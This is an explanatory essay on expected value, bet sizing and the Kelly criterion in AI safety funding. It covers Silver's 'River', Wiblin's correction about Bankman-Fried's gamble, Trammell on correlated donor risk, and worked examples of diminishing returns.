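# Expected value, bet sizing and risk-taking in AI safety strategy and funding

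## How traders and poker players think about risk, and how AI safety took it up

An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Insurers, traders and professional gamblers use it to compare risky options. Over roughly the past fifteen years, some charitable donors have come to use it too. Many of them are connected with effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and quantitative reasoning to do the most good. Effective altruists fund much of the work on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, and they brought to it habits that traders and poker players had developed for handling money.

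Those habits affect what people in the field do. A funder may back a project that will probably fail because success would be worth so much. A researcher may estimate a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and offer to bet on milestones along the way. Judging whether such choices make sense requires a few ideas from probability, and a small bet can introduce most of them.

### Expected value, edge, variance and utility

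Suppose a friend offers to pay you $4 if a coin lands heads and asks for $2 if it lands tails. The bet's expected value, or average profit, is 0.5 × $4 − 0.5 × $2 = $1. (The example comes from *The Bookmaker* (2024), The Point's hostile review of a book about gamblers by the American election forecaster Nate Silver.) The edge is the expected profit per unit staked, which here is $1 / $2, or 50%.

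Nobody finds edges like that for long. Silver, who once played online poker for a living, told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) that a sports bettor is probably winning or losing about 1% of the money staked. FlowingData quotes Silver as writing that, on a typical bet about the margin of victory, a bettor has to be right about 52.5% of the time to cover the bookmaker's commission. Someone who is right 53% of the time therefore makes about one cent per dollar staked.

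Variance measures how widely results scatter around the expected value. The person flipping coins with a generous friend has a 50% chance of losing any single flip, but less than a one in a thousand chance of being behind after a hundred flips. The sports bettor who wins 53% of bets still has about a 46% chance of being behind after a hundred equal bets. Silver adds that most experienced bettors skip such games, partly to reduce variance and partly because they can't know their model is right. The second reason matters more for AI safety, because an edge is always an estimate and a small error can erase a thin one.

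A bet's expected value can change from negative to positive when only the probability estimate changes. In November 2016, a $100 bet on Donald Trump winning the presidency at five-to-one odds stood to win $500. At the Huffington Post's 2% chance of victory, the bet had an expected value of minus $88. At Silver's 29%, it was plus $74. Prediction markets stood at around 17%, according to *Book review*, an investor's assessment of Silver's book, which made the expected value plus $2.

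So far we have measured value in dollars, which are often the wrong unit. A utility function measures how good each amount of money, or each outcome, is for the chooser's goals. *Be more ambitious*, a piece of advice for people who want to do good, points out that most people would prefer a certain $10 million to a 20% chance of $100 million. The gamble is worth twice as much in expected dollars. One common utility function is logarithmic, so every doubling of wealth counts the same. For someone with $100,000 in savings, the sure $10 million amounts to between six and seven doublings. The gamble offers a one-in-five chance of about ten doublings, or two on average, so an expected-value calculation that uses this utility function also favors the sure $10 million.

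### Three claims that people confuse

When effective altruists say that they maximise expected value, listeners often hear several claims at once. The first, about method, is that a person facing uncertainty should list the possible outcomes, estimate the probability of each and weight its value by that probability. The second, about the world, is that money for good causes has nearly constant value, so the tenth billion dollars does almost as much good as the first. The third, about values, is that a person should be risk neutral about good done and rank options by expected good alone, so that an even chance of saving 200 lives is exactly as good as saving 100 for certain.

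A donor can maximize expected value without treating every dollar as equally valuable. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Expected value theory*, a short reference entry, explains that the standard theorem about rational choice does not imply that altruists should be neutral about monetary risk. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* discusses a choice between a certain $1 billion for charity and a 10% chance of $15 billion. The gamble has the higher expected payout, at $1.5 billion. But suppose that nobody else funds the same work, and that fifteen times the money does less than ten times the good because the best projects get funded first. Then a donor who is risk neutral about good done should take the certain $1 billion, because it does more expected good.

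The usual argument for constant value omits this step. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), a critical blog post, quotes advice from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers that do good. The advice is that helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one, so high-risk, high-reward options can make more sense for altruists than for people pursuing their own interests. This reasoning is about people helped, and it applies to money only if ten times the money helps about ten times as many people, which depends on the projects available and can vary by field. *Clarifications* makes the more careful claim that the value of extra money falls more slowly when it is spent on others than when it is spent on oneself. That claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't establish how slowly the value falls.

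A person can also accept the method and refuse to be risk neutral about good done. Faced with a programme that saves 100 lives for certain and another with an even chance of saving 220 or none, such a person may estimate everything carefully and still choose the certain 100. One way to describe the choice is as maximising the expected value of a utility function that gives each further life saved a little less weight. The research group behind Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* has worked through alternatives to plain expected value maximisation, in part because many people think that plain maximisation puts existential risk above every other cause. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

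A risk-neutral altruist may accept expected value as the right standard and still think that most actual calculations are too rough to follow exactly. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Silver for 80,000 Hours in 2024, takes roughly this position. He treats an expected value estimate as one factor in a decision and thinks it should be checked against common sense.

### Four habits and how they reached AI safety

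People put these ideas into practice through four habits. The first is assuming near-linear utility, which means that additional money for good causes stays nearly as valuable as the total grows. The second is sizing bets by formula, usually the Kelly criterion, a rule for what share of one's money to stake. The third is stating explicit probabilities, including p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The fourth is betting publicly on such beliefs, risking both money and reputation.

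Probability and betting are historically linked. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat developed probability theory to answer a friend's question about a dice game. In the twentieth century, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's uncertainty by the bets they would accept. On their view, someone who gives an event a 10% chance should be willing to bet on it at any odds better than nine to one, and someone who refuses all such bets gives others reason to suspect that they don't really believe the 10%. The Point observes that statisticians had mostly treated the betting as a metaphor, while Silver takes it literally. Many people in AI safety also take it literally.

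A fairly small group of people brought these habits from games and trading to AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, the first part of a long response to Silver, describes his own path through competitive card games and sports betting to the trading firm Jane Street. A 2006 act of Congress wrecked both his sports betting and Silver's online poker. Mowshowitz now writes mostly about AI. Sam Bankman-Fried also traded at Jane Street before he founded the crypto exchange FTX. He became one of effective altruism's largest donors, until FTX collapsed in 2022. Silver said in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024) that Jane Street and its competitor Susquehanna have a reputation for hiring former poker players. In *Nate Silver, On The Edge*, he told a former colleague, Walt Hickey, that he had just run into friends who had gone from poker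 to effective altruism to managing investments.

Others spread the method by teaching it. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* introduces it with a free beer that has a 1% chance of containing poison, which almost anyone would refuse, then moves on to choices about how to do good. The movement is small enough that a few former traders can have a lot of influence. Silver thinks a historian could trace most of its ideas through ten or twelve people, in small networks at Oxford, around San Francisco and on the internet.

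Expected value reasoning also reached the AI companies. Silver reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him in 2022 that AI could go catastrophically wrong but was worth the risk because it would probably end global poverty and lengthen lives. People who want to slow AI down make the same kind of argument with different numbers.

### Silver's River

Silver's book, *On the Edge* (2024), treats all of these people as members of one culture, which he calls "the River". He contrasts it with "the Village", the mostly left-of-centre establishment in government, the media and universities. The River includes poker players, sports bettors, hedge funds, venture capitalists and crypto founders. Silver places effective altruists further upstream, along with rationalists, an overlapping community that is devoted to reasoning better and very concerned about AI risk. In WBUR's *Nate Silver talks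 risk in his new book 'On the Edge'* (2024), he said the River's members are very analytical and extremely competitive. Wiblin would put the use of expected value ahead of both traits.

Mowshowitz, who counts himself a member, is convinced that the River is real, though he jokes that every book of this kind needs a "fake framework". Unlike the popular picture, his definition says that members look for risks with positive expected value but may be risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving about how much to take on. In *Art of risking everything*, Jayanth Varma draws a sharper division between investors who stake only a calculated fraction of their wealth, so that they survive to bet again, and founders who stake everything on a single venture. Both groups use expected value, but they would give a charitable foundation opposite advice, which is a reason to be cautious about judging the River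 as a whole.

Silver first praises the willingness to make trade-offs openly. He describes a dog that ran into the New York subway shortly before rush hour. Officials had to choose between the dog and the commuters on one of the city's busiest lines, and they stopped the trains. Silver argues that someone has to make such choices, and that governments would make them better with more cost-benefit analysis. He also credits effective altruists with sincerity and large practical gains. He guesses, offhand, that money for malaria nets does 100,000 times as much good as a gift to Harvard's endowment. He respects venture capitalists for their patience and their understanding of variance. A fund that makes fifteen or twenty long-shot investments a year can expect most of them to disappoint and still hardly ever have a bad year.

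That last argument depends on the investments failing separately, because twenty bets that all lose in the same crash behave much like one big bet. In *What Nate Silver gets wrong about the gambling economy*, Dave Karpf complains that the book lacks any notion of systemic risk, and his complaint applies most strongly to this argument.

Silver's criticisms of effective altruists are mostly about feedback. A poker player with a bad model loses money and finds out. Effective altruists have less "skin in the game", he told Wiblin, so they learn less about the limits of their models. He also thinks they trust people too easily and become committed to guesses they first labelled as rough. He expects the problem to get worse as a field matures and the easy wins run out, because donors then chase smaller advantages and, as with the 53% bettor, a small modelling error can make the expected value negative.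 He put the risk of AI doom at 2–20%. He would probably give the area more money, but spread it across more varied teams because he worries about groupthink.

Poker players call it "tilt" when emotion makes someone play badly, and Silver thinks a winning streak can cause it as easily as a losing one. Someone who wins a couple of contrarian bets gets money and the pleasure of proving people wrong, and then tends to make bigger bets. Silver thinks Bankman-Fried applied expected value badly because he saw no diminishing returns to wealth and accepted a high risk of ruin. Jim Lynch, a retired chief actuary, blames the style of reasoning more than Bankman-Fried himself. He says people who "bet it all" talk constantly about expected value and ignore the probability of ruin.

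Silver argues that because a good bet can lose, it is fair to judge the process behind it. This is his favourite defence against hindsight and the hardest part of his outlook to test. A statistician's review, *Uncertainty is unpleasant and we work hard to talk it away* (2024), gives the poker version as "evaluate the strategy, not the play." Mowshowitz considers attention to process the most underappreciated of the habits Silver lists. It guards against outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what could be known when it was made. But it can also excuse almost anything. The Point's reviewers mock it as a creed in which a gambler who follows the process is righteous even after losing everything. A bad process will show in the results of ten thousand poker hands, but it may not show in the results of three or four large grants.

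The book can't show that the habits work. Silver spent three years talking to about 200 people, and most of his leading characters are famous because they won. When Hickey raised this problem, Silver agreed it was fair to say he should have heard more from the losers. Testing whether thinking in expected values makes people successful would require following equally quantitative people who went broke, and the book has only a few of them.

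Election forecasting shows how slowly evidence of a forecaster's skill can accumulate. Wiblin asked Silver about a paper whose simulations suggest that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 presidential elections, or 96 years, to show with 95% confidence that the forecasts beat guessing. Silver answered that congressional races and primaries supply more data, and he challenged the academics who wrote the paper to a substantial bet. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no earlier cases to score, so people in AI safety need less direct evidence to judge whether near-linear utility, bet sizing, explicit probabilities and public wagers have improved reasoning about AI risk or been used to justify overconfident bets. They have to look at how these habits have affected decisions about money, forecasts and strategy so far.

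## Does money for AI safety lose value as it grows?

Effective altruists have argued since at least 2012 that money for good causes barely loses value as it grows, so donors can take bigger financial risks than people who spend on themselves. Carl Shulman made this case in 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012), using the example of a Google software engineer deciding whether to leave and start a company. The engineer would gain little from a tenth pair of shoes but could still vaccinate another child with a tenth donation. Shulman concluded that the engineer can often value a one-in-ten chance of donating $10,000 as highly as a certain $1,000 donation.

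If that is right, people who plan to give their money away should be unusually willing to start companies. Shulman cited Robert Hall and Susan Woodward's data on American start-ups with venture capital. The average founding team made $9.2 million from its shares, but two-thirds of the teams ended up with less than $1 million, and the top 2% of companies produced about half of the money. Shulman added that the argument holds only if the donations stay small relative to the cause, because a huge donation uses up the best opportunities.

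Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, argued that donors should be roughly risk neutral about money when they give to large charities that can easily expand, but not when they give to small new ones, because a small group can't absorb a windfall quickly.

In an April 2022 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Sam Bankman-Fried guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good things to do. He pointed to the world's eight billion people, government budgets in the tens of trillions of dollars, and the cost of fighting one tropical disease, which he put at $1 billion a year. Wiblin agreed that returns to doing good hardly decline on the scale of any one person's fortune, "so you kind of want to just be risk neutral." That is plausible for a donor who will fund anything from malaria nets to pandemic preparedness, but less so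 for one who funds only AI safety, a small field in which a single fortune can be larger than all the other funding.

### How much curvature it takes to change the answer

Economists describe how fast money loses value with a utility function that has a single adjustable number, η (eta):

U(W) = W^(1−η) / (1−η)

W is the money available and η is the curvature, also called relative risk aversion. With η = 0, utility equals W, so every dollar adds the same amount. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so utility is the natural logarithm, ln W, instead. The value of one more dollar is W^(−η), so doubling the money multiplies the value of the next dollar by 2^(−η). The next dollar is then worth 71% as much as before the doubling with η = 0.5, half as much with η = 1, and a quarter as much with η = 2.

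Small changes in η matter a great deal when outcomes vary widely. Hall and Woodward calculated the guaranteed sum that would be worth as much to a founding team as its uncertain payoff. If η is 0, that sum is the full expected payoff of $9.2 million. It falls to $2 million if η is 1 and to $600,000 if η is 3.

The choice between a certain $1 billion and a 10% chance of $15 billion comes from Wiblin's written summary of Bankman-Fried's view, which recommended the gamble. Suppose first that this donor is the field's only funder and that a field with no money does no good. Measuring in billions, the certain sum is better when

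1 > 0.1 × 15^(1−η)

That requires 15^(1−η) to be less than 10, so 1−η must be less than ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85. The certain billion is therefore the better choice whenever η exceeds about 0.15. This is very little curvature, since with η = 0.15, doubling the field's budget lowers the value of the next dollar by only 10%.

Other funders change the calculation because they already pay for the best projects, whether or not the gamble succeeds. If they supply B billion dollars and utility is logarithmic in total funding, the certain billion adds ln((B+1)/B) and the gamble adds 0.1 × ln((B+15)/B) on average. When other funders supply $5 billion, the certain billion adds more utility (0.182 versus 0.139). When they supply $20 billion, the gamble adds more (0.056 versus 0.049). The two options are equal when B is about 11.5.

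| Money from other funders | The certain $1 billion wins if curvature exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| $5 billion | 0.57 |
| $11.5 billion | 1.0 |
| $50 billion | 3.5 |

Without the formula, the test is whether the average dollar of the $15 billion would do more than two-thirds as much good as the average dollar of the $1 billion. That depends on what the extra $14 billion would buy.

Tomasik's essay contains a rough estimate of that kind. He thought he would find it very hard to spend $1 billion well, since he had taken years to find a few charities with budgets of about $1 million that he considered exceptional. He thought a foundation's staff could search for him but would choose somewhat different projects from the ones he wanted, and that applicants would reframe their existing plans to please him. He guessed that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable as $1 million.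 If curvature is constant, η is then at least 0.10 to 0.17. On these numbers, a sole funder would be close to indifferent between the certain billion and the gamble, even though Tomasik generally favoured risk neutrality.

### Wiblin's correction

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the journalist Matthew Yglesias pointed out the error in the summary, and Wiblin published a correction, *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. Wiblin wrote that he had tried to describe Bankman-Fried's view quickly and had made it sound like his own. He said that calling the gamble "totally rational" was somewhere between an oversimplification and an error. Returns diminish when a donor has billions to give, and they diminish sooner in niche fields than in global poverty.

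He estimated that $15 billion would more than double the money going to the neglected problems Bankman-Fried cared about most, and might multiply it by as much as five. The last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. Wiblin leaned towards the certain billion but thought there was a theoretical case for either option. His numbers put the choice near break-even. By the formula above, the two options are equal when the last dollar does 43% as much good as the first if $15 billion doubles a field's money, or 46% as much if it multiplies that money by five.

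His more important point was that a failed gamble also hurts other people. People build organisations and careers around the funding they expect from a foundation. If the funder stakes the whole endowment and loses, they are left with half-finished work, and the result can be worse than if the foundation had never existed. The calculations above assign losing a value of zero. If every dollar does equal good but losing causes some harm, the gamble is worth $1.5 billion minus nine-tenths of the harm. It is then worse than the certain $1 billion once the harm outweighs the good that about $560 million would do. Even a donor who sees no diminishing returns to money could therefore reasonably turn it down.

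A commenter named Misha objected that the post never examined actual returns curves. Misha wrote that it is trivial to show that diminishing returns imply some caution, and that showing this gives donors little guidance. Preferring the certain billion would require the value of the marginal dollar to fall roughly threefold as $15 billion came in. (This is about right if the value falls linearly, since it would then average two-thirds of its starting level.) Misha doubted that it would fall so far. Open Philanthropy, then effective altruism's largest funder, had not changed its standard for global health grants much when its funds changed substantially. In AI safety, donors with far more money might buy a large stake in TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, or help a company such as Anthropic match its rivals' research budgets.

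Wiblin replied that he had only meant to show that he understood his critics, and that he didn't consider the question settled. He had left out the mathematics of logarithmic returns partly because readers might give too much weight to a simplified model. He added that a controlling stake in TSMC would tie up more than $200 billion, around a hundred times what anyone had spent on targeted AI alignment work. To match existing grants per dollar, the stake would have to be extraordinarily valuable or the grants very poor. Misha was right that the answer depends on the shape of the returns curve, which neither of them had measured. But the examples of large-scale spending on AI safety were speculative, and a donor who stakes an endowment on finding such projects later is adding a second bet to the first.

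Another commenter asked how Wiblin could have published a view he considered severely misguided. Wiblin answered that he had always held the more cautious view, but had wanted to show ordinary donors why they needn't be very risk averse, because almost none of his listeners had billions. He thought a person choosing between $1 million and a 10% chance of $15 million should usually take the gamble, because $15 million spread over several years would raise funding for the causes he favours by less than 1%. He regretted not adding that this holds only if the donor isn't taking the same risks as everyone else in the field.

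### When donors gain and lose together

That last condition undermines much of the original argument. In *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)*, Christiano (2013) rejects the intuition he starts from, that an altruist who is tiny beside the world's other philanthropists should be risk neutral. People tend to give in proportion to their incomes, so when markets do 10% better, charities can expect about 10% more money. A small donor whose investments follow the market will have more money when charities have plenty and less when they are short, however many other donors there are.

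Tomasik reported that in the financial crisis of 2008–09 the stock market fell by 38%, gifts to Yale by 28% and individual donations to MIT by 32%. He still doubted that the effect was large enough to make donors nearly as cautious as ordinary investors. Christiano also favoured risky investments, but his reason was that shares have historically returned so much more than safe bonds that most people seem to hold too few of them.

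The economist Philip Trammell reviewed the whole debate in 2023 and reached a more cautious conclusion than either of them. He assumed that a donor should be risk neutral about the good done, so his caution applies only to money.

To show why small donors are not exempt, he imagined a billionaire whose ideal portfolio is 60% shares and 40% bonds. The billionaire gives $1 million to each of 1,000 managers, and the first 999 all choose that mix. The last manager has no reason to put everything into shares, even though a loss in that account alone would hardly matter to the billionaire. If the market crashes, the other 999 accounts will lose money as well. Donors who support the same cause are in the last manager's position whenever they hold similar investments, because they face correlated risk, meaning they gain or lose at the same time.

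A modest correlation between the gamble's payoff and other funders' wealth can reverse the choice between a certain $1 billion and a 10% chance of $15 billion. With logarithmic utility and $20 billion from other funders, the gamble was the better option. Suppose instead that the others hold $30 billion if the gamble pays off and just under $19 billion if it doesn't, which still averages $20 billion. The gamble then adds 0.1 × ln(45/30), or 0.041. The certain billion adds 0.1 × ln(31/30) plus 0.9 × ln(19.9/18.9), or 0.050, because it usually arrives when the field has less. The certain billion is now better by more than 20%, although the donor's size and the odds haven't changed.

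According to Trammell, a small donor should decide how risky the combined portfolio of everyone funding the cause ought to be, compare that with how risky it is now, and invest to move it toward that level. The donor should take a lot of risk if the other funders are too cautious, and as little as possible if they are even slightly too bold.

The strength of this argument depends on the strength of the correlation. In global health the correlation may be fairly weak, since a drought or an epidemic can strike in a year when shares do well, and the poorest people own few shares. Trammell accepted that this might justify a riskier portfolio for fighting poverty, but he still expected some correlation over decades, because a long slump would leave governments, other donors and poor families with less to spend. In AI safety the correlation comes mostly from the donors, since many of the largest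 ones made their money in technology. But if AI companies boom when AI is advancing dangerously fast, safety money might be most useful in the years when funders have the most of it. Trammell thought this possible, but he also thought a boom might be a sign that companies had AI well under control, and he left the question open.

### Independent risks, start-ups and everyone else

When a gamble is unrelated to other donors' fortunes, how much a donor should bet depends on their share of the cause's funding. Trammell's example is a coin flip available to only one person, who wins slightly more than the stake on heads and loses the stake on tails. A donor who provides nearly all of a cause's funding should bet only a small part of it. A donor who provides a tiny share should bet everything, because the cause will have about the same amount of other money either way, so each dollar won or lost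 is worth nearly the same.

Few investments resemble that coin, and start-ups are the main exception. Founders usually have to keep a large share of their own companies, because buyers worry that a founder who wants to sell knows something bad about the company or will work less hard after the sale. Most people dislike having their wealth tied to one company, so a start-up has to offer a high expected return before anyone will found it. A small donor can earn that return without minding the risk specific to the company. Trammell agreed with Shulman on this. Tomasik added that two altruists with the same goals should normally join different start-ups. If each company has a 3% chance of paying $10 million, splitting up nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them succeeds, which is worthwhile if money beyond the first $10 million would be much less useful.

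But start-ups also rise and fall with the market, and technology start-ups tend to move more than the market. Donors who found companies add that risk to the pool, so Trammell argued that donors without start-ups should offset it by investing more cautiously than they otherwise would. Suppose the ideal combined portfolio is 60% shares and 40% bonds, and start-ups carry twice the market risk of shares. A pool with 30% in start-ups and 70% in bonds then has about the same market exposure. Because founders also earn a return for bearing the risk of their individual company, the ideal pool contains somewhat more than 30% in start-ups, and everyone who doesn't own one should hold only bonds.

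This advice assumes that the community owns many start-ups, so individual failures roughly average out. If most of its money comes from two or three companies, their failures matter too, and the other donors should look for investments that do well when those companies do badly. Effective altruism was in that position in 2022, when FTX failed, cryptocurrencies crashed, and Meta and Asana, the companies behind the movement's other large fortune, lost most of their value. Trammell did not attribute this entirely to bad luck. An endowment in safe assets would have kept its value and could have paid for work that suddenly had no funder. Shares in Anthropic have since created the same problem.

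Future donors make the pool even riskier. Financial advisers often tell young people to hold mostly shares, on the grounds that decades of future wages are like a large, safe bond. Some writers have extended this advice to philanthropic movements, which expect most of their money to come from future supporters. Trammell thought the opposite applied to effective altruism. Causes go in and out of fashion, and many of the movement's new donors are technology founders, so its future income looks more like a risky share than a bond, which is a reason to hold safer assets today.

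### What anyone knows about the curve

How much any of this should change a portfolio depends heavily on η. In a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, the best share of wealth to hold in stocks is the extra return that stocks pay over bonds, divided by η times the variance of stock returns. Trammell used an extra return of 5 percentage points and a yearly volatility of 14%, which gives a share of about 2.55/η. By this formula, a donor with η = 0.375 should borrow enough to hold stocks worth almost seven times the endowment, and a donor with η = 1 should hold about two and a half times. The conventional 60% is best only if η is about 4.25. Trammell warned against applying the model directly, because it leaves out sudden crashes and the costs to a charity of firing staff and moving offices when its funding drops.

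For individuals, most published estimates of η are well above 1. In 2021, Open Philanthropy estimated η at 0.375 for global health by fitting a curve to another organisation's rough projections. Trammell argued that this measured how fast grants would lose value if one type of spending rose and everything else stayed the same. Investors need to know how much more valuable grants become when other donors, governments and the poor all have less, and that effect is probably larger. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, had tried to estimate it in 2020 and got at least 1, and possibly more than 3.

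Trammell did accept one argument for lower curvature. A donor who will support any cause can move to another when the first has less use for more funding, so the value of extra money falls more slowly than it would within a single field. Under assumptions he considered vaguely reasonable, this could cut the curvature by more than half. The argument applies much more to a general foundation than to a fund committed to AI safety. Trammell guessed, with wide uncertainty, that philanthropists in effective altruism should take only slightly more investment risk than individuals do for themselves.

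He also worked out a simple model for existential risk, in which each extra unit of spending buys another independent safeguard and a catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails. Each unit then removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, and the curvature, η, rises in proportion to total spending. If $1 billion removes 10% of the remaining risk, η is about 0.1 when the field has spent $1 billion, 1 at $10 billion and 3 at $30 billion. Under this model, early funders therefore have reason to take more risk than later ones.

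In this model, the certain billion removes 10% of the remaining risk. Fifteen billion dollars would remove 79%, so a one-in-ten chance of getting it removes 7.9% on average, and the donor should take the certain sum. The gamble is better only if $1 billion removes less than about 6% of the risk, so the case for taking the certain sum grows stronger the more effective a donor thinks the money is.

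Estimates for AI safety itself are recent and rough. Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies priorities for longtermist donors (those who prioritize the long-run future), wrote in 2026 that a year of work by the whole AI safety nonprofit sector is worth about 50 billion times as much as one marginal dollar. If the sector spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year, its average dollar does 25 to 50 times as much good as the next one would. If the curvature η is constant and below 1, the average dollar is worth 1/(1−η) times the marginal dollar, so his figure implies an η of 0.96 to 0.98, which is almost logarithmic.

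That inference is weaker than it looks, because a field could have a few superb early projects followed by many ordinary ones that are all about equally good. The average dollar would then be worth far more than the marginal dollar, but the next billion might be worth about as much as the one after it, and a donor would have little reason to avoid gambling today. Stein-Perlman's figure is also one person's judgement of impact, and nobody can check it against results. He uses it to value people too, so a researcher who contributes one part in 5,000 of the sector's work would be worth $10 million a year to donors. He adds that newcomers to the field usually contribute much less than the average, and that paying for useless work or for grifters is worse than burning the money. If he is right about that, a careless funder's last grants could have negative value, which the formula does not allow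 for at any η.

Returns seem to diminish because there are too few people. According to *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, a list of possible large-scale projects in AI safety, much of the field lacks good founders and researchers more than it lacks money. It is meant for a time when donors have used up the easy opportunities, and its author thinks much better options than those on the list are available now.

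The economist Charles Jones modelled how much society as a whole should spend on reducing AI risk (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, how soon it would arrive and how well spending would reduce it. The estimated best level of spending was slightly more than 8% of GDP, which for the United States would be over $2 trillion. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked. Jones varied the effectiveness of spending because nobody knows it, so his result doesn't show what a donor's next billion dollars would achieve. But it suggests that even if good projects are scarce today, enormous sums could be useful once governments and companies have built the capacity to spend them.

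Christiano had made a similar distinction in 2013. A donor who has thought of one good use for $1 million will waste a second million if it must be spent at once, but with time to think may find a use for it that is nearly as good. Returns can therefore diminish much more slowly over a decade of spending than over a year. Funders who expect transformative AI within a few years don't have a decade, so the faster short-run decline applies to them.

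## How much to stake: the Kelly criterion and the case for betting more

A donor who knows roughly how fast money loses value still has to decide how much to risk on a particular gamble. Gamblers and traders who make repeated bets often start from the Kelly criterion, which is to stake the share of their money that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. Sam Bankman-Fried said publicly that he would bet more than that. The formula does not by itself prove that this was a mathematical mistake, although some critics treated it as proof after FTX collapsed.

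The rule comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who learns baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. With a perfect wire, the gambler should stake everything on every game and would double his money each time. But if noise on the wire makes some of the tips wrong, a gambler who always stakes everything will eventually lose it all, so Kelly worked out how much to hold back.

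Let p be the probability of winning, b the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins (so b = 1 at even money), and f the fraction of one's money staked. A win multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the gambler wins a share close to p, so the logarithm of his money grows on average by

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per bet. Logarithms are useful here because repeated bets multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum that settles down to its average. A larger f raises the first term and lowers the second. Growth is fastest where the two effects balance:

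pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly fraction:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

This is the edge, pb − (1 − p), divided by b. So a bettor should stake nothing without an edge and, at a given edge, should stake less on long shots than on near-certainties.

### How the average can rise while almost everyone goes broke

Suppose a coin wins 51% of the time and pays even money. The Kelly fraction is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%, so a gambler with $1,000 stakes $20 on the first flip, then $20.40 after a win or $19.60 after a loss. The money grows by about 0.02% per flip, so doubling it typically takes around 3,500 flips.

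Staking everything has a higher expected value, because each flip turns a dollar into $1.02 on average. After ten rounds of double or nothing, the gambler has either 1,024 times the starting money or none. The chance of winning all ten flips is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. Average wealth therefore rises by 22% (1,024/840 is about 1.22), compared with only 0.4% for the Kelly bettor.

The average and the risk of ruin can rise together because each round bankrupts 49% of the remaining gamblers but doubles the money of the rest. After 100 rounds, average wealth is more than seven times the starting amount, but all of it comes from the case where the gambler wins every round. The chance of that, and so of having any money left, is less than 1 in 10^29. Kelly accepted that staking everything maximises expected capital, but thought this would be "little comfort" to a gambler who was almost certainly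 broke.

### Bankman-Fried's thread

Bankman-Fried explained his approach to bet sizing in a Twitter thread in December 2020. *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, an essay Constantin wrote after the collapse, quotes much of it. Bankman-Fried began with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and pays even money. A Kelly bettor with $100,000 would stake half of it on heads. He then proposed a "wackier" bet, with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly fraction for this bet is 0.1 − 0.9/10,000, so the same bettor would stake just under $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would probably stake about $50,000, because his utility function was "closer to linear." He explained this much as he later did to Wiblin, by saying that the problems he wanted to fund were enormous.

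His stake doesn't fit that description very well. A bettor with linear utility would put in the whole $100,000. Under the constant-curvature utility function introduced earlier, the best stake satisfies

((1 + bf) / (1 − f))^η = pb / (1 − p)

Staking half is optimal when the curvature, η, is about 0.76, which is much closer to logarithmic utility (η = 1) than to linear utility (η = 0). The payoff in this example is so large that even a small departure from logarithmic utility makes the optimal bet much larger.

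The large payoff also makes overbetting look safer than it usually is. Someone who repeatedly staked half their money on this gamble would still typically get richer, at a bit under 40% of the Kelly growth rate. But on the 51% coin, five times the Kelly fraction is 10% of the bettor's money on every flip. The typical bettor then loses about 0.3% per flip and is down 95% after 1,000 flips, even though average wealth across bettors has risen more than sevenfold.

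### Does the rule depend on logarithmic utility?

Bankman-Fried described Kelly as the right rule for people with logarithmic utility, which he didn't have. Constantin replies that he misunderstood where the logarithm comes from. In her view, it appears because repeated bets multiply, and anyone who cares about long-run wealth should bet Kelly whatever their attitude to risk. Kelly himself wrote that his gambler used logarithms for a reason unrelated to how the gambler valued money. He showed that in a game that never ends, the Kelly bettor will eventually overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and then stay ahead.

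But Kelly also conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. Demski's *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility* builds on this point. When bets are independent and a person values every dollar equally, expected wealth after two rounds is the starting money multiplied by the average return of each round. Staking everything both times maximises each average, and therefore the product. On a double-or-nothing bet with an 80% chance of winning, this strategy multiplies expected wealth by 1.6 each round, while a Kelly bettor stakes 60% and multiplies it by 1.36. Those averages already include the chance of going broke, so subtracting more for ruin would count it twice.

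Constantin knew of this argument and tried to reconcile it with her own by suggesting that the all-in bettor wins only in scenarios that have zero probability but still count toward the expected value. A commenter pointed out that this can't be right, because a set of outcomes with zero probability adds nothing to an expected value. An unbroken run of wins has zero probability only in an infinite game, which nobody can play. After any finite number of bets, its probability is tiny but positive, and the payoff is large enough to make up for it.

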